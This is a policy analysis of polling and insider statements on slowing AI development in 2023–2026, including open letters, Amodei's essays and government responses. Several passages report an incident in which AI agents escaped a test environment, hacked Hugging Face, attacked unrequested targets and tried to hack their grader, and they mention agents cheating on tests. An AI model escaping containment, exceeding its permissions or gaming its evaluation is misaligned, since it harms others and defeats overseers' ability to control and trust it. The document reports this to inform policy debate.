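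Researchers at the University of Vienna and LMU Munich found that people who believe AI destroys more jobs than it creates are less satisfied with democracy and participate less in debates about future technology. Their experiments indicate that the belief contributes to both. One of the researchers, Granulo, told ScienceBlog that such beliefs "are not fixed" and that messages can change them by stressing that democratic choices shape AI's course. The finding resembles the lost-effort route, but the belief was about jobs, and people who expect to lose work to AI may become disillusioned with democracy for reasons other than helplessness.

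Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed about 6,200 Americans real quotations without naming their sources. One came from David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, who wanted to "help our companies win" by removing red tape. Only 35% agreed with it and 21% disagreed. By comparison, 60% agreed with Pope Leo that the builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment". No second group saw the same quotations with the names attached, so the study could not measure how much the names affect agreement.

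### Warnings from executives and a real incident

For *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in late July and again in August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It told participants who was speaking, and they turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a script. The July script said that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

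In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard about the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says risks that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

The conservatives apparently gave the executives little credit for warning that their own products could cause a catastrophe, even though such a warning seems to go against their interests. Survey respondents had likewise given the car makers little credit. The conservatives may have suspected the executives of exaggerating their products' power, or may simply have disliked the executives, and Engagious' summary doesn't show which.

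The focus groups can't show how much more persuasive the incident was. Engagious did not assign people to scripts at random, and the August script had other changes too. It acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the more popular claim that it is dehumanizing. Focus groups are also small, and people in them influence one another.

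Participants raised doubts about feasibility themselves. Some liberals expected companies to ignore regulations or the government to enforce them badly, yet they were receptive to the specific rules Engagious described. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if America regulated itself, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement, treating the obstacle as a reason for a different measure. In July, participants had supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the policies did not lose support when the executives failed to convince conservatives.

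*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on a larger sample of 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize people, and messages about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. The paper attributes this partly to people having no personal experience they can connect with extinction. The reaction to the Hugging Face story fits that explanation, since the story described something that had already happened. The paper also notes that the public ranks AI well below problems such as war and unemployment. When few voters care strongly about an issue, officials and lobbyists have more freedom to decide it, so an insider's judgment could matter a great deal without changing public opinion.

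### Polls that mention China

Polls are the clearest evidence of what people say they want, but they can't show a message's effect unless pollsters randomly vary the message. In June, the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of approaches (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

| Choice | Preferred the first | Preferred the second |
|---|---|---|
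| Mandatory safety rules or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety rules or a temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

The AI Policy Institute says that these questions included the case against regulation, but the full wording in its *AI Toplines* (2026) only describes each option, without mentioning China, cost or enforcement. The answers therefore show what people prefer before anyone has raised an objection.

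In the last two rows, the ban won 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was safety rules, a difference of 42 points. People who chose the rules may still have supported a ban, since they could name only one favorite. But no message in these experiments changed support for a policy by nearly as much. When an insider says "a ban is unrealistic, but safety rules are achievable", drawing attention to the rules may reduce support for the ban more than calling it unrealistic does.

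Other questions did mention foreign rivals. In one, the AI Policy Institute told voters that some leaders wanted to stay ahead of foreign competitors, then asked whether the government should focus on safety reviews or on helping American companies develop AI quickly. In another, it asked about shared international safety standards and included the objection that China would carry on without restrictions. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a poll in which Fox News asked people to choose between careful development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

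| Question | For caution or shared standards | For speed or against the standards |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reviews or faster development, June 2026 | 69% | 19% |
| Shared international standards, June 2026 | 55% | 26% |
| Careful or rapid development, December 2025 | about 80% | about 20% |

Support was lowest for the international standards, which Republicans favored by only 49% to 33%. This may be because the question described China as an opponent that would ignore the rules, but it also included a warning about foreign influence over American companies. Every respondent heard these objections, so the poll can't show how much they reduced support.

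In April 2023, YouGov compared different versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% among people who heard no arguments, 61% among those who heard arguments in favor, and 60% among those who heard both sides. The opposing arguments made almost no difference, although one brief question is very different from a public campaign.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters whom the polling firm Change Research surveyed in April preferred stricter AI rules even if America might lose its lead as a result. Republicans were less enthusiastic than others, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. In a Change Research survey a year earlier, a majority also wanted America to keep its lead, and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI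 as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports a similar view.

Voters may accept falling behind China, though, if regulation makes the world safer. People who call a slowdown futile argue instead that China would build the same dangerous systems anyway, so Americans would fall behind without becoming safer. A voter could reject the first argument and still be persuaded by the second. Only the question about international standards came close to the second argument, and even there the stated worry was mainly that America would slow down while China did not.

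### Expecting superhuman AI and wanting to stop it

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) provides the best evidence on whether the public sees advanced AI as inevitable. It reports a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In the survey, 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI, meaning AI much better than the best humans at almost every mental task, and 23% expected something to prevent it. Yet 64% thought developers should either never build it or first show that it was safe and controllable.

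These two majorities must overlap. At least 31% of adults both expected superhuman AI and wanted such limits, which is the overlap if everyone who did not expect it wanted the limits. That minimum is nearly half of those who expected it, and the true share is probably higher.

Someone who expects superhuman AI to arrive one day may still think regulation can work, since they could expect companies to build it slowly under strict rules. But Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* also reports that around half of respondents expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly with minimal safeguards. Many people evidently want rules that they do not expect to get, since 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, 64% supported an immediate pause, and only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible.

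Bryson Gillette found that people who scored well on a quiz about what AI can already do were more likely to expect superhuman AI than those who scored badly (77% versus 54%), and they also wanted stronger regulation. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were less likely than average to expect it (59%), and 46% of them supported unrestricted development. This is close to the opposite of what we would see if a sense of inevitability greatly reduced support for limits. Knowing more about AI could make people both more worried and more convinced that it will keep advancing, which would hide a discouraging effect of inevitability, though a large effect would be hard to hide completely.

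Together, the polls and experiments suggest that perceived inevitability lowers stated support for limits on AI by a few percentage points at most, though this estimate is a judgment based on indirect evidence. It is consistent with the German climate experiment, in which beliefs about what parliament would do changed briefly but support did not. Policymakers may react differently. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that Senator Richard Blumenthal treated the technology's inevitability as a reason a pause wasn't feasible, although he knew that various experts had called for one.

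### The missing experiment

A direct test would tell randomly chosen people that a pause is impossible and vary who says so. Of the ten groups needed, one would read only a neutral description of a pause. The other nine would also read a message, each group getting a different combination of three messages and three speakers. The messages would be that a pause is unrealistic because rivals would not stop, that a pause is realistic, and that a pause is realistic if governments can inspect large data centers. The speaker would be unidentified, a university AI researcher, or an executive of an AI company. Researchers should use real quotations where they can, to avoid deceiving participants, and keep each message's reasons the same for all three speakers.

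The groups would have to be larger than usual. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a preregistered trial, plans for 250 people in each main group. The table shows the smallest difference between two groups that an experiment would detect four times out of five at the 5% significance level, starting from 64% support for a pause.

| People in each group | Smallest detectable difference in support |
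|---|---|
| 250 | 12 points |
| 740 | 7 points |
| 1,450 | 5 points |
| 2,260 | 4 points |

With 250 people in each group, researchers would probably miss a 7-point effect, which is how large the effect of generals' opposition to a war was. With 740 in each group, or 7,400 in total, they could detect a 7-point difference between an executive and a researcher who gave the same message. Combining the responses for all three speakers would let them detect a difference of about 4 points between two messages. It would be harder to learn whether having an executive as the speaker strengthens a "realistic" message more than an "unrealistic" one, because that test compares two differences, which would have to be about 10 points apart for researchers to detect the gap.

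Asking people beforehand for their opinion of a pause would lower these thresholds to about 5, 3 and 7 points if their earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.7. However, people who have just stated an opinion may be reluctant to change it. A sample of 7,400 is large but not unprecedented, since Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for an experiment on AI and politics.

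The researchers should ask respondents separately whether a pause would work if countries tried it, how likely countries are to adopt one, how many other people want one, and whether they want one themselves. Respondents should also choose between a pause and weaker safety rules, since the 2020 primary voters and the poll on a ban both suggest that feasibility matters most when there is a rival option. To measure effort, the researchers could ask each person to divide a $100 prize they might win between themselves and a group campaigning for a pause, as in Fang and Innocenti's carbon tax experiment. A second survey a month later would show which effects lasted.

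If hearing a policy called "unrealistic" reduced donations and expectations but left support unchanged, that would be good evidence that the label discourages people from putting effort into a policy they still support. A larger effect from the executive or the researcher than from the unidentified speaker would suggest that listeners defer to insiders. If the executive's "realistic" had the largest effect of all, that would suggest that ordinary listeners give extra credit to a statement against the speaker's interest, though the focus groups and the car makers' endorsements give little reason to expect this.

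Researchers should run the experiment soon, because experts may lose their influence if AI becomes a strongly polarizing issue, as Guisinger and Saunders found on other issues. Battiston and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that AI had not yet become strongly polarizing in advanced democracies.

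## Slowing AI: from "untenable" to a shared proposal, 2023 to 2026

Insiders rarely change their judgments of feasibility quickly enough for others to see what effect those judgments had. In January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that substantially slowing AI was untenable. That September, he published a plan for slowing it, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, broadly agreed with him. The reversal is a natural test of whether the earlier judgment had been holding the idea back, but its effect is hard to isolate because AI also advanced very quickly that summer and a serious security incident alarmed many of the same people.

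### Three years of "impossible"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk was among those who signed, but no leading lab stopped.

Amodei has given two different reasons for rejecting a pause. The first is that others would not cooperate. He warned the Senate about America's adversaries, and in an interview he called a pause "just not possible" because rival countries would carry on and investors with trillions of dollars at stake would resist. He gives the second reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks.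 He compares studying them for signs of danger to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

If he is right about those models, people who dropped the idea of a pause on insiders' advice lost little. But his argument applies only to a pause at that time. Unlike the claim that a pause is "just not possible", it was no reason to neglect preparations for a later one, such as research on how to verify that everyone had stopped.

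Although leading insiders had been calling a pause impossible, the polling firm Verasight found in the summer of 2025 that 67% of respondents supported one. YouGov in 2023 and the Future of Life Institute in 2025 also found majorities in favor. In October 2025, a group of experts and public figures went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for it.

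Amodei's January essay stated the verdict most strongly, but it included two qualifications that most summaries left out. He thought "a slight moderation" was possible. If America denied advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to authoritarian countries, it would gain a lead of a few years, and democracies could use part of it to build AI more carefully. A common legal framework could restrain the race between companies in those democracies. He added that American policymakers had largely rejected even these proposals, because there was so much money to be made.

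His other qualification was that there was "a decent chance" much more significant action would eventually be justified, but only if people had stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

The essay is also inconsistent about predictions. Amodei warned that the belief in inevitable doom is "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", and he distrusted neat theoretical stories about how AI systems will behave. His passage on slowing AI contains no such warning, although it uses the same kind of reasoning, from general incentives to a confident conclusion about what governments will do. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accused him of "narrowing the window of potential actions" and of dismissing anyone who spoke more plainly.

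### What the employees asked for

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Amodei. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

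Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints the full letter, which is only a few sentences long. The signers warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow the whole field. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop those "technical and governance tools".

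The letter's signers did not ask anyone to slow down. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, called the letter "softpedaling". He argued that engineers would immediately close a bridge if they thought it as dangerous as many experts think AI is. Mowshowitz shares much of Soares's worry but thinks a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signers, and less senior ones.

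The signers of the July letter agreed with Amodei's January essay that no means of enforcing a slowdown existed. Amodei had given this as a reason why a slowdown could not happen, but the signers gave it as a reason to build the means. Doubts about detecting secret nuclear tests had similarly led the American government to spend more on seismology. The facts about enforcement had hardly changed in the six months between the essay and the letter, which shows that people can draw opposite advice from the same technical judgment.

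Most employees did not sign. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that on the evening of July 28 the signers made up about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The others may have disagreed or may never have seen the letter. Senior people seem to have signed at a much higher rate, perhaps because the organizers approached them first. There is no survey of AI researchers' views on slowing down like the one of Czech doctors, and a petition can't replace one because it counts only the people who agree.

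The letter still seems to have changed what insiders believed about one another. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was glad that "this is consensus across labs", though 4% of the staff is far short of a consensus. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI forecast *AI 2027*, published revised odds for how AI development might go. He had become more optimistic that people would choose a cautious path, which he said was largely due to the letter. Second-order beliefs like these drive the threshold model.

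### Agreement and dissent in September

On September 6 Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved the problem of controlling AI well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common and that governments would make international coordination a top priority (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

Amodei published his plan six days later. It has three steps, which he does not think must happen strictly in order.

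In the first step, each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step at once, without waiting for other companies. In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Some of this would need government help because it raises legal problems. In the third step, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

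Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, collected the responses of other industry leaders.

| Leader | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Progress should be slower than it could be, though it will still be rapid |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right"; competitors should test one another's models |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct but the details need work |
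| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomes deliberate pacing, but a handful of companies must not control it |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each company should make sure its own models are safe |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Market forces are enough, and no new laws are needed |

Zuckerberg and Huang said a coordinated slowdown was unnecessary because companies that cause harm face legal liability and customers want products that work. They were questioning whether a slowdown was desirable and did not say it was impossible. Their position is also convenient for Meta, which is trying to catch up, and for Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips.

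It is less obvious whether Amodei was speaking against his own interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that binds every company would tend to preserve the leader's position, and Amodei himself wrote that a coordinated one need not sacrifice "commercial advantage". DuPont's support for limits on CFCs in 1986 had also looked more selfless than it was. Altman's agreement is somewhat stronger evidence, because a company that is behind gives up a chance to catch up. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's computers, so OpenAI had a reason to look responsible.

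### Feasibility, risk or a duty to try

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about a slowdown, and both are about risk rather than feasibility. The January and September essays can nonetheless give the impression that he decided a slowdown was feasible after all.

The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, cooperated closely, and tried to hack into the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

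Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June between the other two essays, helps to explain the change. He wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had until then concentrated on modest measures, such as requiring companies to publish their safety procedures, because these "have felt like all that was possible". He now asked for mandatory third-party testing and for government power to block the release of dangerous models, as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft. He thought that Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos Preview had made the danger to cybersecurity undeniable, and that policymakers were more open to action as a result.

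| Essay (2026) | What is feasible | How great the risk is | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | A "slight moderation", by denying chips to autocracies | Serious, but not yet proven enough for much stronger action | Limited rules and export controls |
| June | More than before, since policymakers are more open | Undeniable in cybersecurity | Mandatory tests and power to block releases |
| September | Coordination among democracies with government help; agreement with autocracies uncertain | Large-scale damage possible within 6 to 12 months | Slow down |
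| November | A pause or stop is still infeasible | The "most treacherous stretch" | Laws that include speed limits |

His judgment of political feasibility changed less than the headlines suggested. The second step of the September plan resembles the legal framework he had already thought possible in January, and he remained doubtful about the third step. According to Huamani, he acknowledged that his proposals would be hard to achieve and wrote that "we owe it to humanity to try". Someone who thinks the odds are poor can still believe in that duty if failure would do little harm and success would be very valuable. In January, he had treated poor odds as a reason to put the idea aside.

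Amodei (2026) also distinguished pacing from pausing more firmly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was still "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he thinks it can be built safely. All three reasons explain why a pause would be undesirable, but only the first has much to do with whether one could happen, and it assumes that other countries would not join. He added that if "we" ever stopped believing AI could be made safe, "we would stop". He therefore regards stopping as something Anthropic could choose to do, so "infeasible" must refer to getting everyone else to stop.

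Lifland (2026) disputed this the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writing on behalf of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. Lifland and Amodei disagree largely about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. America might be able to take that long without an agreement with China, if its lead is big enough. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, far longer than America's lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

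Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Trying to negotiate would test whether an agreement is feasible. The pause would use up part of America's lead, but without some such attempt nobody will learn whether the pessimists were right about China.

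### Does a conditional promise commit anyone?

Critics of these proposals object that a company that offers to slow down if everyone else does can keep going at full speed as long as one rival refuses, and Zuckerberg refused within days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it advertised as a "generational leap", three days before its chief scientist warned against scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry on September 8 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

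The signers answer that they lack an agreement. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that companies had to coordinate because none was willing to stop by itself. Another OpenAI employee said that in the letter the signers asked the government for something the labs could not do on their own. In late July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

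The effect of insiders' statements depends a lot on whether that description is correct. Suppose there are two labs, and each can pace itself or race. The table shows what each choice is worth to one of them, on an arbitrary scale.

| This lab's choice | If the other lab paces | If the other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |
| Race, if racing alone is less attractive | 3 | 2 |

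In a prisoner's dilemma, the lab should race whatever it expects the other lab to do, because racing is worth 5 rather than 4 if the other lab paces itself and 2 rather than 0 if it races. An insider who says that nobody will slow down is right, and making the labs more hopeful would not change that. But if racing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because the lab fears losing control of its own systems, its best choice depends on what it expects. Let p be the chance that the other lab will pace itself. Pacing is then worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so the lab should pace itself when p is above two-thirds. In this case, saying that nobody will slow down can make it true by convincing each lab that the other will race.

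The break-in may have moved some labs toward the last row by making them more afraid of what they were building. Geoff Penington, another OpenAI researcher who signed, said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wished they were harder to find. But a lab's fear doesn't help unless its rivals know about it. Outside evaluators could help with that, since a lab that lets them in lets others check whether it is really pacing itself.

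They would not be enough in a true prisoner's dilemma. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish banks, whereas the evaluators in Amodei's plan could not punish anyone. In the example, a fine of 2 for racing would reduce the value of racing to 3 if the other lab paced itself and to 0 if it did not, so pacing would never be the worse choice. Amodei seems to accept part of this objection, since he called on governments to require evaluators at every leading company and proposed legislation in November. However, no government can fine both an American lab and a Chinese one.

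Companies' unilateral actions are better evidence of their intentions than their statements. By November Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators, but it did not delay its share sale. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its development work after the break-in. New York State Assembly member Alex Bores accused technology companies of having long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits.

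Such critics gained more evidence in October, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Four months earlier Amodei had asked for government power to block dangerous releases. The bill's conditions would have made that power much narrower than the one aviation regulators have.

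### What officials did

Federal officials had started to restrict AI before the employees wrote to them. In mid-July Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the Trump administration still opposed regulation in public, but that officials privately admitted they could not leave AI companies entirely alone. Fears about cyberattacks had already led them to improvise restrictions twice that summer. Fortune (2026) adds that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures slowed the release of finished models but did not limit the development of new ones. Still, they show that the government could make leading companies wait when most insiders had not yet asked it to.

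State legislators were the first officials to call for pacing itself. On September 3 the main sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked all the leading labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they wrote that coordinated efforts "to pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

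The legislators almost certainly borrowed that phrase from the employees' letter, though they did not mention the letter. They justified their request with recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies. These incidents seem to be why they considered the insiders' remedy urgent. All of them had already sponsored AI safety laws, so they needed less persuading than most politicians.

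The legislators asked the labs to act because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. Five weeks earlier, the labs' employees had asked the government to act because the labs could not do so alone. Both groups had good reasons, but nothing will happen if each waits for the other. The two requests are compatible if companies agree on terms and a government makes them binding, which is roughly the second step of Amodei's plan.

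The White House did not adopt the insiders' new position. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, four days before Amodei's plan, that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", the same argument Amodei had made in January. After the plan came out, President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals Altman and Musk*. If officials had only been deferring to insiders, they should have softened their position when the insiders did. Bessent and Trump probably had their own reasons for wanting to go fast, and the insiders' old verdict was at most a convenient argument for them.

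On September 29 Trump met AI executives at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes his terms for them as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. Six companies signed a voluntary accord providing for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta was among them, which suggests that the accord did not require the coordinated slowdown Zuckerberg had rejected. Amodei thought the accord recommended steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. The federal government therefore accepted something like the first step of Amodei's plan but left out the second.

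The White House also made a small move toward the third during a Chinese state visit in September, when it took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't limit anyone's AI development, and officials would normally have been preparing for such a visit long before Amodei's essay. But it counts against the claim that nothing can be agreed with China. The think tank IFP has since recommended that the United States use its talks with China on AI to draft joint guidelines on rapid progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. IFP's report, which begins with the employees' letter, is the clearest example of the letter helping to put a technical option on the agenda.

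Members of Congress proposed stronger measures than the insiders wanted. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, and pause advanced AI development. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Later that month Amodei proposed "speed limits" to keep AI development from becoming fully automated. Casar's narrower ban is much stricter than Amodei's speed limits, but both address the danger the employees had described in July.

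| Proposal | Main demand | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State legislators' statement | Labs negotiate a verifiable pacing framework | A request, with no legal force |
| White House accord | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Signed by six companies, voluntary |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Introduced, not law |
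| Ban on AI that builds better AI | Stop self-improvement specifically | A stated priority for the next Congress |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluation, with blocking only through a court | Anthropic promised to revise part of it |

By December, American politicians could readily propose slowing AI, but no government had adopted the idea. Sanders and Casar went further than the leaders of any AI company, so they can't have been waiting for those leaders to call for a pause first. The insiders' alarm may have made their bill look less eccentric to colleagues, but votes or co-sponsors would be better evidence of that than the bill's introduction.

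### Did the public move too?

A direct answer would require putting the same question to similar samples before July and after September. The polls from 2023 and 2025 can't provide one because their questions differed, and the polls on SB 1047 showed how much wording alone can change the results.

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, which came just before the break-in and the letter, is a good baseline. If the institute asked another thousand voters the same questions, it could reliably detect a change of about 6 points in the share who prefer a temporary ban to no regulation (63% in June). The share who prefer a ban to safety rules (21%) is more interesting, because insiders' new attitude should help a ban most when voters are comparing it with a policy that seems more realistic.

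Even a clear rise in public support would not show that insiders caused it, since the Engagious focus groups suggest that the break-in itself was persuasive. Public support also had less room to rise than official attention, because a majority had already supported a pause for three years, while almost no prominent official had proposed one.

### Which came first

The order of events is the best available evidence on what caused the change.

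| Date in 2026 | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| June | Amodei asks for mandatory tests; Anthropic publishes research on self-improving AI | Insiders |
| By mid-July | Federal officials have restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Officials |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Incident |
| July 28 | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Insiders |
| September 3 | State legislators ask for a pacing framework | Officials |
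| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | New capabilities |
| September 6 | Pachocki hopes for voluntary slowdowns | Insiders |
| September 8 | Coxon announces his departure | Insiders |
| September 8 | Bessent says America can't pause | Officials |
| September 12 | Amodei publishes his plan | Insiders |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Officials |
| November 30 | Amodei proposes legislation with speed limits | Insiders |

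The employees' letter could have caused the state legislators' statement, and the phrase they share suggests that it contributed. Amodei's September essay can't have caused the statement, because it came nine days later.

The letter was probably not a reaction to the break-in. It doesn't mention the break-in, which became public only about a week earlier, and the organizers would have struggled to agree on a text and collect more than a thousand signatures in that time. But the news may well have persuaded people to sign, and it certainly affected how others read the letter. Mowshowitz wrote that before the break-in he would have opposed forcing labs to slow down, because he thought it premature, and that afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might need to halt some of its work. In August, he observed in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people had become far more alarmed as they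 learned more about the incident.

Coxon's departure is a less convincing cause. It drew a lot of attention, and Evan Hubinger, who leads research on AI alignment at Anthropic, supported his warning and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. But Amodei published a detailed plan, with a commitment from his company, only four days later, so someone at Anthropic must already have been working on it. Coxon's departure may still have affected when the plan appeared.

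Rapid progress is harder to separate from the rest, because it changed the insiders' minds as well as everyone else's. Amodei named faster progress as one of his two reasons, and the employees were worried about the automation of AI research. In that case, the insiders' role was partly to bring new facts to officials. A state legislator can read about a break-in in the newspaper, but cannot know whether AI is speeding up its own development inside a private company unless people who work there say so. The letter may have mattered most because it gave outsiders information they could not get any other way.

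A comparison within the year suggests that the insiders had some influence of their own. In the first half of the summer, alarming capabilities led federal officials to delay the release of particular models, but nobody in office proposed pacing the whole field. After the employees' letter, several did. The break-in could also explain the change, because it raised the question of control and not just of misuse. But an escaped AI system could equally have led politicians to demand better security, stricter liability or the punishment of OpenAI. The escape would not by itself have given them the idea of a negotiated, verifiable limit on the speed of AI research at every company. That idea, and the words for it, came from the insiders. The will to act on it seems to have come mostly from events, and the insiders' change of mind was not enough to create that will at the White House.

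## How insiders should speak about what is feasible

Insiders who want AI to slow down have to decide how much of that view to share in public. Some safety researchers think anyone who wants a pause should say so, however unlikely it seems. Others think they would lose the influence they need to win smaller measures if they asked for a pause.

### Candor or strategy

Leahy and Gabe argued for candor in a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They had often heard researchers, investors and politicians reason that stopping progress toward human-level AI would be great but is infeasible, so it is better to advocate something feasible. People who do this keep quiet about what they really want, because others might take them less seriously if they said it.

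Leahy and Gabe call this lying, since it predictably leads people to believe something false. They also think it helps keep a pause infeasible, because each researcher who stays quiet makes it harder for others to speak. People kept telling the two of them that they were a minority voice. They reply "YOU ARE the Overton window" to anyone who feels stuck in it. Their main example is the responsible scaling policy, an AI company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more dangerous. They accuse researchers of praising these policies publicly while privately believing that all development of such models should stop.

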